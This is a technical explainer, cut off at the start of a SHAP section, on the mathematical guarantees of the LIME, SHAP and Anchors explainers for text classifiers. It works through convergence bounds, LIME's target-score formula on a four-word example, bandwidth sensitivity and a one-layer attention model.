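# Do local explanation methods for text models have sound mathematical foundations and guaranteed performance?

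## How a text prediction is explained by changing its words, and what could be guaranteed

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as restaurant reviews into positive and negative. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a particular review was classified as positive. A local explanation accounts for the prediction on one document, usually by highlighting a few words and sometimes attaching a number to each. It does not describe how the model behaves on other documents. The method that produces the explanation is called an explainer, and it is separate from the model.

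The best-known explainers for text are LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which appeared between 2016 and 2018. They change words in the document, run the model on the changed copies and infer from its outputs which words mattered. Researchers still apply them to large language models. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats SHAP and LIME as the traditional methods, and objects mainly that scoring every single word is slow on long texts and misses meanings that span several words. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents local explanation and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as the two main routes to understanding such models.

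Critics object that nobody has shown these explainers to be correct. The strength of this objection depends on what "correct" means, and critics and defenders have used the word in at least five senses.

### The setting and a running example

The model is a function $f$ that takes a document and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the document belongs to some class, such as "positive". The explainer is "model-agnostic", meaning that it can submit any text to the model and read the confidence, as often as necessary, but has no access to the model's parameters. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, argued for this restriction because many of the best classifiers are not interpretable, and because an explainer that ignores their internals will also work on future classifiers. Since the explainer's only evidence is the model's behaviour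 on changed texts, the explanation depends heavily on how the explainer changes them.

A perturbation is a changed copy of the document. The simplest way to make one is masking, which replaces a word with a fixed placeholder token such as UNK, short for "unknown". Some explainers instead delete the word or replace it with another word of the same part of speech.

A very small case makes the later theorems easier to follow. Take the document "food is very good" and a model that returns 1 exactly when both "very" and "good" are present, and 0 otherwise. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, use this case in their analysis of Anchors. Some of its perturbations look like this:

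| Copy of the document | "very" present | "good" present | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| food is very good | yes | yes | 1 |
| UNK is very good | yes | yes | 1 |
| food is UNK good | no | yes | 0 |
| food is very UNK | yes | no | 0 |
| UNK UNK UNK good | no | yes | 0 |

Each of the four words can be kept or masked, which gives sixteen combinations, and the model returns 1 on four of them. If an explainer masks each word independently with probability 1/2, the average output is therefore 1/4.

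This is a transparent model, meaning it is simple enough that we know the right explanation in advance. "Very" and "good" matter equally because the rule treats them alike, while "food" and "is" do not matter at all. An explainer that gives "food" a large score is clearly wrong.

Even so, two good explainers could give different correct answers for this document. An explainer that looks for the words that are enough to secure the prediction should return both "very" and "good", while one that looks for the smallest set of words whose removal would overturn it should return only one of them, and either will do.

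### LIME, SHAP and Anchors

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many copies of the document with words deleted at random and records the model's confidence on each. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this confidence based on which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its word score.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the word scores of SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A word's score is the change in the model's output when that word is added to those already present, averaged over all the orders in which the words could be added. The number of word subsets doubles with every extra word, so on longer texts practical versions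 estimate the average from a sample.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed a method of the same name as an alternative to their own LIME. It returns a set of words without scores. The set must have high precision, which means that if those words stay and the others change at random, the prediction must stay the same with a probability of at least 0.95. Among the sets that meet this requirement, the method favors those that apply to the widest range of texts, and in practice it searches for short ones.

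The explainers also treat repeated words differently. When LIME selects "good" for deletion, it removes every "good" in the document. Anchors masks each occurrence separately, so a word with high multiplicity (one that occurs many times) will nearly always remain somewhere in the copy. This difference can determine which words appear in the explanation.

### TF-IDF, the representation behind most of the proofs

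Proving what an explainer will output requires a formula for the model, and nobody has a usable one for a large neural network. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) concede in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, a short companion paper on Anchors, that ensuring the right behaviour on a cutting-edge model is "difficult, if not impossible". They propose checking explainers on models that people can already interpret, namely linear models and if-then rules like the one above. Most of the proofs apply these models to text represented by TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency").

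TF-IDF turns a document into a list of numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. The number is large when the word is frequent in the document and rare in the collection of documents, or corpus, on which the representation was built. If word $j$ occurs $m_j$ times in the document, and $N_j$ of the corpus's $N$ documents contain it, its entry is

$$\varphi_j = m_j v_j, \qquad v_j = \log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1 .$$

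Suppose the corpus contains 999 reviews. If "the" occurs in all of them, its weight $v_j$ is $\log 1 + 1 = 1$. If "delicious" occurs in 99, its weight is $\log 10 + 1$, about 3.3, and a review that contains "delicious" twice has an entry of about 6.6 for that word.

Three features of this representation make proofs tractable. Word order disappears, so only counts matter. A word is present exactly when its entry is above zero, so the rule about "very" and "good" becomes a condition on two numbers. UNK does not occur in the corpus and therefore has weight zero, so masking a word is the same as removing it. The default version of LIME uses a variant that divides the whole list by its length. This makes the algebra harder, because deleting one word changes the entries of all the others.

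Current language models have none of these features. Their output depends on word order and context, and a placeholder token can also affect it. A theorem about TF-IDF models therefore does not automatically apply to them. An explainer that fails on a two-word rule has a serious defect, but passing this test, the easiest available, does not show that it will work on a language model.

### The complaint

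Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) wrote in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that LIME "comes without theoretical guarantees" and that, even for simple models, one could not be sure it behaved accurately. If a model depends only on the presence of one word, its explanation should give that word a high weight, but before their paper nobody had proved that LIME's explanations of text do so. They made the same criticism of the field's other methods, "with the notable exception of SHAP", and called it a risky bet to use such methods on far more complex models.

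*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) makes the broader criticism that existing methods for text are often complex, "lack mathematical foundations, and their performance is not guaranteed". It argues that people use the steps inside each explainer (sampling, approximating the model near the document, and measuring importance) without having studied their effect, so the explainer can be as hard to understand as the prediction.

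Others had raised parts of this earlier. Lundberg and Lee observed in 2017 that LIME's settings, such as the weighting of copies by closeness, "are made heuristically". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) documented sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. The inventors of these methods had been more confident. Ribeiro and colleagues argued, without proof, that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies receive little weight. They made stronger claims for Anchors, which they said offers "high-probability guarantees" and explanations that are faithful by construction.

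The 2023 complaint is too strong if taken literally. By then SHAP had a uniqueness theorem, Mardaoui and Garreau had proved results about LIME on text, and the three researchers who made the complaint had analysed Anchors. They were also introducing a rival explainer, FRED, which gave them a reason to present the alternatives as weak. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim in the body of their paper, that it is often unclear how explainers perform on simple and already interpretable models.

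*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that methods for explaining an already trained model can succeed in principle, but that standard practice does not guarantee the conditions they need, because ordinary training optimises only for prediction. If that is right, a better explanation method would solve only part of the problem, since the model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "the words that mattered".

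### Why it matters in medicine and law

In the LIME paper's opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor uses the list to decide whether to trust the prediction. The list helps only if its symptoms are the ones that influenced the prediction. Mardaoui and Garreau have the same worry about software that summarises patients' records. Such a system can be nearly perfect on test data for the wrong reasons, and can have tragic results once a hospital relies on it.

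Explanations can reveal that a classifier makes predictions for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Users could not have seen this fault from the accuracy figure. If an explainer had missed "Posting", they would still not have seen it, and they would have had a false reason to trust the classifier.

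The legal examples use tables of personal data rather than text, but they raise the same difficulty. An anchor for one prediction of re-arrest combined being male, black and unmarried with having one to five prior offences and a crime that was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. An explanation used in this way is evidence in a dispute, and the other side may reasonably ask how reliable it is. Lopardo and colleagues describe a bank officer who must approve or reject an automated loan decision. Some explainers rank highest the features that lie just above or below a threshold, while others favour features with extreme values, so the officer may draw opposite conclusions from the same decision, depending on the explainer. Neither mathematics nor law has settled which explanation is better. The demand for explanations does have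 some legal backing, as Atakishiyev and colleagues trace the idea of a "right to explanation" to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

### Five things a guarantee could mean

**Convergence.** LIME, Anchors and the sampled versions of SHAP choose their perturbations at random, so their output depends partly on chance. The questions are whether the output approaches a fixed value, the target quantity, as the number of perturbations grows, and how many perturbations it takes to get close.

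For a single probability, Wassily Hoeffding settled the matter in 1963. His inequality covers the average of independent measurements that all lie between 0 and 1, and it bounds the chance that this average lies far from the true mean. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the share observed in $n$ samples, then

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \delta\big) \le 2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

An estimated probability is within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence if $\delta = 0.05$ and the right-hand side is at most 0.05. This holds when $n \ge \ln(40)/0.005 \approx 737.8$, so 738 samples are enough. In the running example, where the true average output is 1/4, 738 random maskings give an estimate between 0.20 and 0.30 with at least 95% confidence.

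The required sample size of 738 does not depend on the length of the document or the size of the model. It is conservative because it must hold for every possible value of $p$; for a true value of 1/4, a normal approximation suggests that about 290 samples would be enough. Halving the error to 0.025 takes four times as many samples. The bound applies to one probability fixed in advance, so an explainer that searches through many word sets and keeps the best needs more samples, since one of the many estimates may be off by chance. LIME's scores come from a regression and need a separate theorem.

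Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the target is worth knowing. The 738 samples are enough to estimate the value 1/4 closely, but nobody could tell from 1/4 alone that "very" and "good" are the words that matter to the prediction.

An axiom is a property that we require word scores to have for every model and every document. One typical axiom is that a word with no effect on the model's output must score zero. Another is that the scores plus a baseline value must equal the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of representing missing words, only one additive scoring scheme satisfies their chosen axioms, so the choice of scheme is not arbitrary if one accepts them. The proof does not show whether the axioms capture what a doctor or a judge means by an "important" word.

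A set of words is **sufficient** if the prediction stays the same under every allowed change to the other words. Anchors gives a weaker, probabilistic version of this guarantee. Either claim is incomplete without a stated perturbation set, which is the exact collection of changes it covers. For example, a sentiment model might label "food is very good" as positive and keep that label when "food", "is" or both are masked, but change it when "is" is replaced with "isn't". The words "very" and "good" would then be sufficient under masking, but not if that substitution is allowed.

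**Stability** can mean at least two properties. Repeat-run agreement is how similar the explanations are when the same explainer runs again on the same document. Lopardo and colleagues measure it as the number of words that two explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either. Rewording stability is how little the explanation changes when someone rephrases the document without changing its meaning or the prediction. More sampling can improve repeat-run agreement, but it may not improve rewording stability, because the instability can come from the model itself. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates the sensitivity of an explanation from that of the model it describes, and treats some conflict between robustness and faithfulness as inevitable when the model is very sensitive.

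**Faithfulness.** An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed, whether or not it looks plausible to people. Faithfulness is what most users want, and it is the hardest of the five to check. Lopardo and colleagues concede that there is "no perfect way to verify explanation correctness". If the model is transparent, one can compare the explanation with the known rule. For any other model the evidence is indirect, such as how far the model's confidence falls when one removes the highlighted words.

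### Having one guarantee without another

An explainer that returns the word "food" for every document and every model is perfectly stable across runs and under rewording, and it reaches its target quantity without sampling. But for "food is very good" it picks out a word that the model ignores. Sufficiency can also be achieved without explaining anything. The set of all the words in a document has a precision of exactly 1, because no words remain to be changed. Anchors therefore has to look for short sets.

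*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also has to exclude constant explainers, which it does by requiring that an explanation respond to the model's behaviour near the input. It then proves that if a model's output jumps under arbitrarily small changes of input, no explanation that meets this requirement can be stable at that point. The theorem concerns inputs that can vary continuously, which words cannot, but the running example shows something similar. Masking "very" changes the output from 1 to 0, and a faithful explanation ought to change with it, so requiring the explanation to stay the same would make the explainer worse.

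*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) nonetheless argues that robust (stable) explanations should help to uncover those that accurately reflect a model's reasoning, partly because findings that recur across different interpretations are more likely to be real. This is a reasonable way to choose among explanations that already track the model. But stability alone doesn't show that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, because the explainer that always returns "food" is also stable.

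## Whether LIME's word scores converge, and to what

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's word scores for text converge to a fixed quantity, and they derived a useful formula for it. They also gave a bound on how many perturbations are enough, but it is not useful at LIME's default settings.

### How LIME scores a document

To perturb a document with $d$ distinct words, LIME draws an integer $s$ uniformly from 1 to $d$, picks $s$ of the distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. By default it makes 5,000 perturbed copies this way.

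Because every value of $s$ is equally likely, about half of the copies lose at least half of their distinct words. LIME makes up for this by giving such copies less weight. It describes each copy by a list $z$ of ones and zeros (word kept, word deleted) and takes the cosine distance between this list and the all-ones list of the original, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For a copy with $s$ deletions this distance is $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$, and the weight is

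$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

A small bandwidth $\nu$ makes the weight fall off quickly, and an infinite one gives every copy the same weight. The default is 0.25 (the code has 25 because it multiplies distances by 100). At this setting, a copy has weight 0.87 if it is missing a quarter of its words, 0.50 if it is missing half, 0.14 if it is missing three quarters, and 0.0003 if it is empty.

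LIME then fits a linear model to the outputs $y_i$ of the copies. It chooses an intercept $\beta_0$ and word scores $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j}\beta_j z_{i,j}\Big)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|^2 .$$

The last term is a penalty that pulls the scores towards zero, with $\lambda=1$ by default. It has little effect here because the weights average about one half, so 5,000 copies have a total weight of roughly 2,500, far more than $\lambda$. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore set $\lambda$ to zero. They also leave out the selection step that LIME often uses to limit the number of words it reports. Convergence of the scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the reported list stabilizes, since two words with almost equal scores can keep changing places.

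Some methods called LIME work differently. The LIME in Interpreto, a newer software toolkit, defaults to 100 perturbations and a perturbation probability of 0.5, and it explains the model's raw scores ("logits") instead of its probabilities. Changing the sampler or the output being explained generally changes the target quantity. This also applies to variants such as *LIME-LLM* (2026), in which a language model writes the perturbed texts.

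### The convergence theorem

The fitted scores have an explicit formula, which for $\lambda=0$ is $\hat\beta_n=\hat\Sigma_n^{-1}\hat\Gamma_n$. The matrix $\hat\Sigma_n$ contains how often pairs of words survive together, and the vector $\hat\Gamma_n$ contains the average output when each word survives, both weighted by $\pi$. Both are averages over independent copies, so by the law of large numbers they approach fixed values $\Sigma$ and $\Gamma$. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that $\Sigma$ is always invertible, so the scores approach $\beta=\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma$.

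This argument only requires the model to return bounded values, and the same value whenever it receives the same text, so LIME's scores converge for a large neural network too. Simple models become useful later, for working out what the scores converge to.

The harder part of the theorem concerns speed. Let the model's output never exceed $M$ in size. Then the distance between $\hat\beta_n$ and $\beta$ is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\eta$ if, up to a numerical constant,

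$$n \gtrsim \max\left\{M^2 d^9 e^{10/\nu^2},\; M d^5 e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

At the default bandwidth, $10/\nu^2$ is 160, and $e^{160}$ is about $3\times10^{69}$. The full statement in the paper's supplement includes the constant, $2^9\cdot 70^4$, or about 12 billion. For a review with 35 distinct words, an output between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires more than $10^{96}$ perturbations. LIME uses 5,000. Such a review has only about 34 billion ($2^{35}$) different perturbed copies, so running the model on all of them and computing the target exactly would take far less computation. Even with an infinite bandwidth, the bound would still be about $10^{27}$.

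So the bound gives no guarantee for LIME as people use it. This is a weakness of the proof, not evidence that LIME converges slowly. To show that $\Sigma$ is safely invertible, the proof replaces the weight of every copy with the smallest possible weight, that of the empty copy. The precision lost in this step is then raised to a high power in the required sample size. Mardaoui and Garreau suspected that the dependence on $d$ was also too pessimistic, but said they had not managed to prove a better one.

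Their experimental results differ greatly from what the bound suggests. They ran LIME 100 times with default settings on Yelp reviews to explain small decision trees and linear models, then plotted the spread of the scores against the theoretical values. For a tree and a review with 35 distinct words, the theoretical values fall where the scores cluster. The scores "vary wildly" with only 50 perturbations, and they are less spread out with 8,000 than with 5,000. Accuracy was not visibly worse for a review with a larger vocabulary. The comparison is by eye, as the paper gives no numerical measure of the fit.

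A rough calculation explains the good behaviour. If the errors of the linear fit are treated as random noise of equal size, the usual regression formula at infinite bandwidth gives each word score in a document of a few dozen words a standard error of about $\sqrt{6v/n}$, where $n$ is the number of perturbations and $v$ is the variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained. For outputs between 0 and 1, $v$ is at most 1/4, so with 5,000 perturbations the standard error is at most about 0.017. The default bandwidth raises it to about 0.02. This is an approximation, not a theorem, but it gives the right order of magnitude for practical use. A standard error of 0.02 is harmless when one word scores 0.5, but serious in a long text where hundreds of words each matter a little. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) reports needing about 50,000 perturbations for repeatable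 explanations of texts of up to 3,000 tokens.

Later work has improved the theory mainly by changing the algorithm. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) studies the version of LIME used for images, which keeps or removes each region with probability 1/2 and gives altered copies much lower weights than the text version does. Its bound for this version contains $d^9\,2^{8d}e^{8/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. It attributes the instability of image explanations to these weights. With 20 regions and a bandwidth of 0.25, a typical sample has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so the penalty term outweighs the data. This explanation does not apply to LIME's default for text, where a copy missing half of its words still has weight 0.50.

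To fix this, Tan and colleagues build the weights into the sampling, so that copies near the original are drawn more often and all copies count equally. The target stays the same, and the bound falls to order $d^5e^{4/\sigma^2}$. At a bandwidth of $\sigma=0.25$, the exponential factor alone is still about $10^{28}$. They also found that repeated runs agreed much more closely, including on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model. Some of this improvement may be uninformative, though, because by their formula the new sampler removes a given region with a probability of only about one in nine million at $\sigma=0.25$. With 20 regions, roughly one sample in 440,000 would differ from the original. If the experiments followed the formula, the agreement of 0.998 that they report for images at this setting, from 1,024 samples, may arise because almost every sample was the unchanged image.

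*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) gives a more promising bound, but for a different explainer, which picks each new perturbation for the information it is expected to add. The number of queries that is enough for this explainer grows only linearly with the number of features. Nobody seems to have proved anything comparable for the text version of LIME.

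### The formula for the target quantity

LIME's sampling treats all words alike, so $\Sigma$ has only three different entries. They belong to a family of numbers $\alpha_p$, the average over all copies of the weight, counting only copies in which $p$ given words all survive:

$$\alpha_p=\frac1d\sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\prod_{k=0}^{p-1}\frac{d-s-k}{d-k}\right)\psi\!\left(\frac sd\right),$$

where $\psi(s/d)$ is the weight of a copy with $s$ deletions. At infinite bandwidth this simplifies to $\alpha_p=\frac{d-p}{(p+1)d}$. Inverting $\Sigma$ gives the target score of word $j$:

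$$\beta_j=\frac1{c}\Big\{\sigma_1\,\mathbb E[\pi f]+\sigma_2\,\mathbb E[\pi z_j f]+\sigma_3\sum_{k\ne j}\mathbb E[\pi z_k f]\Big\}.$$

Here $f$ is the model's output on a random copy and $\mathbb E$ is the average over all copies. The constants depend only on the bandwidth and the number of distinct words:

$$\sigma_1=-\alpha_1,\quad \sigma_3=\frac{\alpha_1^2-\alpha_0\alpha_2}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2},\quad \sigma_2=\sigma_3+\frac{c}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2},$$

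with $c=\alpha_0\alpha_1+(d-1)\alpha_0\alpha_2-d\alpha_1^2$.

For a long document and a large bandwidth, a word's score is about three times the difference between the model's average output when that word is kept and the mean of these averages over all the words. A word therefore scores highly if the model's output is unusually high, on average, when the word is kept.

The formula is also linear in $f$, so if a model is the sum of two others, its target scores are the sums of theirs. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so LIME's target scores for the forest are the averages of its target scores for the trees. But converting raw scores into probabilities is not linear, so the explanation of a model's raw score does not directly give the explanation of its probability.

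### The running example

In the earlier example, "food is very good", the model returns 1 exactly when "very" and "good" are both present. With four distinct words and infinite bandwidth, $\alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_3$ are 1, 3/8, 1/6 and 1/16. After division by $c$, the constants $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_3$ become $-6/5$, $22/5$ and $-2/5$. The average output is $\alpha_2=1/6$, lower than the 1/4 under independent masking because LIME's sampler deletes more words on average.

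The average of $z_jf$ is also 1/6 if word $j$ is "very" or "good", since the output is 1 only when they survive. For "food" or "is" it is 1/16, the chance that three given words survive. Hence

$$\beta_{\text{very}}=-\tfrac65\cdot\tfrac16+\tfrac{22}5\cdot\tfrac16-\tfrac25\Big(\tfrac16+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{16}\Big)=\tfrac5{12},$$

$$\beta_{\text{food}}=-\tfrac65\cdot\tfrac16+\tfrac{22}5\cdot\tfrac1{16}-\tfrac25\Big(\tfrac16+\tfrac16+\tfrac1{16}\Big)=-\tfrac1{12}.$$

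LIME correctly identifies "good" and "very" as the two words the model uses, and gives them equal scores. But it also gives "is" and "food", which the model ignores, the same small negative score. More sampling will not remove this error, because the scores for these two words converge to a negative value.

The score for "food" is negative because LIME's sampler always deletes at least one word. If it could also delete none, with each number of deletions from 0 to 4 equally likely, the chance that "food" survives would be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on whether none, one or both of "very" and "good" survive. These chances rise in equal steps, so "food" would add nothing to a linear regression that already includes "very" and "good", and its score would be exactly zero. In the real sampler, if "very" and "good" both survive, at least one of "food" and "is" must be deleted. This lowers the chance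 that "food" survives from 3/4 to 3/8, so its absence becomes a weak sign that "very" and "good" both survive, and the regression gives "food" a negative score.

The distortion shrinks in longer documents, because the missing case is only one of $d+1$ possible numbers of deletions, where $d$ is the number of distinct words. For a two-word rule at infinite bandwidth, each word the rule doesn't use scores $-1/(d(d-1))$, which is less than 0.001 in magnitude when $d = 35$.

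Mardaoui and Garreau note that LIME for tabular data provably gives a score of zero to any feature the model does not use, but they could not prove the same for text. The four-word example shows that it is false for text. LIME therefore violates one of the most natural axioms for word scores, though by a negligible amount in most real documents.

The linear model that LIME fits also approximates this rule poorly. Its intercept is $-1/12$, so for the full sentence it predicts $-\frac1{12}+\frac{10}{12}-\frac2{12}=\frac7{12}$, while the rule outputs 1. LIME does not require the two values to agree on the document being explained. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) calls such agreement the anchoring constraint, and notes that KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP fitted by weighted regression, satisfies it. More sampling brings LIME's fit closer to its target, but the target can still differ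 considerably from the model being explained.

### Rules, trees and linear models

The example extends to any rule that returns 1 when $p$ given words are all present. The gap between the score of a word in the rule and that of a word outside it is

$$\beta_{\text{in}}-\beta_{\text{out}}=\frac{(\sigma_2-\sigma_3)(\alpha_p-\alpha_{p+1})}{c}=\frac{\alpha_p-\alpha_{p+1}}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}.$$

The paper mistakenly prints $\sigma_2+\sigma_3$. The error matters little in long documents, where $\sigma_3$ is small, but in the four-word example it would give a gap of 5/12 instead of 1/2.

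The corrected gap is positive for every bandwidth and document length, so for rules of this kind, LIME's target is guaranteed to rank the words that matter above those that do not. If the rule is a single word, that word scores exactly 1 and all others exactly 0.

The size of a score is harder to interpret. At infinite bandwidth the gap equals $\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$, which is 1 for a one-word rule, 1/2 for two words, 3/10 for three and 1/7 for five. Deleting any one word of a five-word rule overturns the prediction, as does deleting the only word of a one-word rule, yet its score is a seventh as large. A low score can therefore mean either that a word matters little or that the prediction depends on it together with other words.

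Small decision trees are sums and differences of such rules, so linearity takes care of them. One tree in the paper returns 1 if "food" is present, or if "about" and "everything" both are. With a 1 or 0 for the presence of each word, its output is

$$z_{\text{food}}+z_{\text{about}}z_{\text{everything}}-z_{\text{food}}z_{\text{about}}z_{\text{everything}}.$$

In a long document at infinite bandwidth, "food" gets a score of about $1-0.3=0.7$, while "about" and "everything" get about $0.5-0.3=0.2$ each. All other words get scores close to zero. This agrees with Mardaoui and Garreau's observation that words near the root of the tree, which the tree checks first, receive more weight.

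For linear models their result is approximate. Suppose the model multiplies the TF-IDF entry $\varphi_j$ of each word by a coefficient $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results. With an infinite bandwidth, and no single word dominating the document, LIME's target score is

$$\beta_j\approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\varphi_j .$$

So the score reflects both the word's coefficient and its TF-IDF entry, as one would hope. The factor 1.36 comes from LIME's default normalisation of TF-IDF, which raises the entries of the remaining words when LIME deletes others. Without normalisation, the model would be linear in the presence of words, and LIME would return $\lambda_j\varphi_j$. The factor is the same for every word, so it does not affect the ranking.

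The approximation fitted LIME's scores well in 100 runs on a review with 29 distinct words, even though the runs used the default bandwidth and the formula assumes an infinite one. At a bandwidth of 0.05, it overestimated the size of the scores. Mardaoui and Garreau attribute this to the infinite-bandwidth assumption and perhaps to the penalty term, which they can no longer ignore once the weights become very small.

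### Nobody knows the right bandwidth

The limit given by the theorem changes with the bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose one. They found the default of 0.25 unsatisfactory "in many respects". In one of their reviews, the word "came" has a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Even with unlimited sampling, two users with these different settings would get stable scores that disagree on whether the word counts for or against the prediction.

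In the running example the ranking survives but the numbers move a good deal:

| How LIME samples and weights the copies | "very", "good" | "food", "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth close to 0 (no penalty term) | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Default bandwidth, 0.25 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| Infinite bandwidth | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Each word deleted with probability 1/2, equal weights | 0.50 | 0 |

A small bandwidth puts nearly all the weight on copies with a single deletion. The gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant words then approaches 1, which is the drop in output from deleting only "very" or only "good". A large bandwidth also gives weight to copies that have lost most of their words, where deleting "very" often changes nothing because "good" is already gone. The two settings measure different things about the model. Both are reasonable to measure, but a user who accepts the default bandwidth chooses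 one without knowing it.

Using the smallest possible bandwidth does not solve the problem, because the penalty eventually outweighs the fit to the data. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, 2022) shows this for the tabular version, whose default bandwidth is 0.75. On a dataset of wines, LIME returned zero for every feature when the bandwidth was 0.1. On credit data, *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that a slight change of bandwidth reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. Those figures are for tables, where LIME samples and measures distance differently, and there seems to be no comparable count for text.

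Choosing the bandwidth whose linear model best predicts the real one on fresh perturbations may not be a reliable way to get stable scores. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found in its experiments that changes in sampling altered the coefficients and their ranking without a comparable change in how well the fit predicted held-out outputs, so two fits can predict about equally well and still give different explanations. The default bandwidth of 0.25 has also spread to new settings. For example, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses it to score whole sentences of a prompt to a language model.

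### A model with one layer of attention

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) works out LIME's target for a small network built on attention, the central mechanism of modern language models. This network is closer to a language model than decision trees on word presence are. Each position $t$ in the text has a share of attention $\alpha_t$ (unrelated to the $\alpha_p$ above), and the shares add up to 1. Each position also has a list of numbers $v_t$, called its value, which depends on the word and its place. The network averages the values, weighted by the shares, and a final linear layer $W$ turns the average into a score. Several such units, called heads, run in parallel, and the model averages their scores.

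LIME here replaces words with UNK instead of deleting them. Write $\alpha_{h,t}$ and $v_{h,t}$ for the attention and value of UNK at position $t$. For a single head, the theorem gives the word at position $t$ a target score of

$$\beta\approx\tfrac32\,W\big(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t}\big),$$

and with several heads one takes the average. The theorem assumes an infinite bandwidth, a document without repeated words, and bounded attention scores and values. The document must also be long, but still much shorter than the model's maximum input length $T_{\max}$.

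If this is right, a word's score depends on what it contributes compared with what UNK would contribute in its place. A word can receive a lot of attention and still score about zero if its value has no effect on the final layer's output. Lopardo and colleagues consider this an advantage of LIME over the common practice of reading attention shares directly as explanations. Under the formula, the explanation also depends on the choice of placeholder, because a word that contributes about the same as UNK will score close to zero.

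The proof does not establish the size of the score. The error term printed with the theorem grows with $T_{\max}$, which would make the result uninformative. The appendix shows that a minus sign is missing, and that the intended errors shrink like $T_{\max}^{-3/2}$ and $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon-2}$ for a document of $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon}$ words. But these errors are for a single position, and the proof does not add them up over all $T_{\max}$ positions. Their sum could match or exceed the main term, which is only of order $1/T_{\max}$.

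Two simple cases show that this matters. In the first, every position and every token, including UNK, has the same value. The network's output then never changes, so LIME's scores are exactly zero, but the formula gives a non-zero score to any word whose attention differs from that of UNK. In the second, the network attends equally to every position, whatever the words are. Its output is then a sum of one contribution per word, and a linear regression returns each contribution itself, but the formula returns 3/2 times that contribution. The extra factor seems to come from treating all numbers of deletions as equally likely, even among copies that keep a particular word. Such copies tend to have lost fewer words, which the 2021 analysis of LIME correctly takes into account. With the right probabilities, the factor is 1.

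The formula does better in experiments than these cases suggest. On a review of 99 tokens, 71 of them distinct, its predictions are close to the scores from five runs of LIME. One possible reason is that masking words in a trained network can shift their share of attention to the remaining words, which would raise the scores much as normalisation does for TF-IDF. Over the whole test set of film reviews, the average distance between LIME's scores and the formula was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. Lopardo and colleagues do not report the size of the scores, so this figure could mean a close match or a poor one. The formula is probably a fair guide to what LIME responds to in such a network, but this evidence does not justify using it to predict the scores.

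There is no specific formula for deeper networks. Lopardo and colleagues explain that approximation errors could build up from layer to layer, and that the assumptions made for one layer may fail in the next. They trained a six-layer classifier and compared LIME's scores on one review with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was $-0.424$, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs of the scores. No later theorem appears to cover LIME on a transformer with several layers. For the language models now in use, the theory guarantees that LIME's scores converge, but it gives no usable bound on how fast, and it describes their limit only through the general formula.

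## What the Shapley axioms guarantee for word scores

In the running example, LIME converges to a small negative score for "food", a word the model ignores. The axioms behind SHAP's Shapley values rule out such errors, but they apply only after someone has decided what the model outputs for every subset of the document's words. Much of the disagreement about SHAP is over that decision.

### The Shapley value of a word

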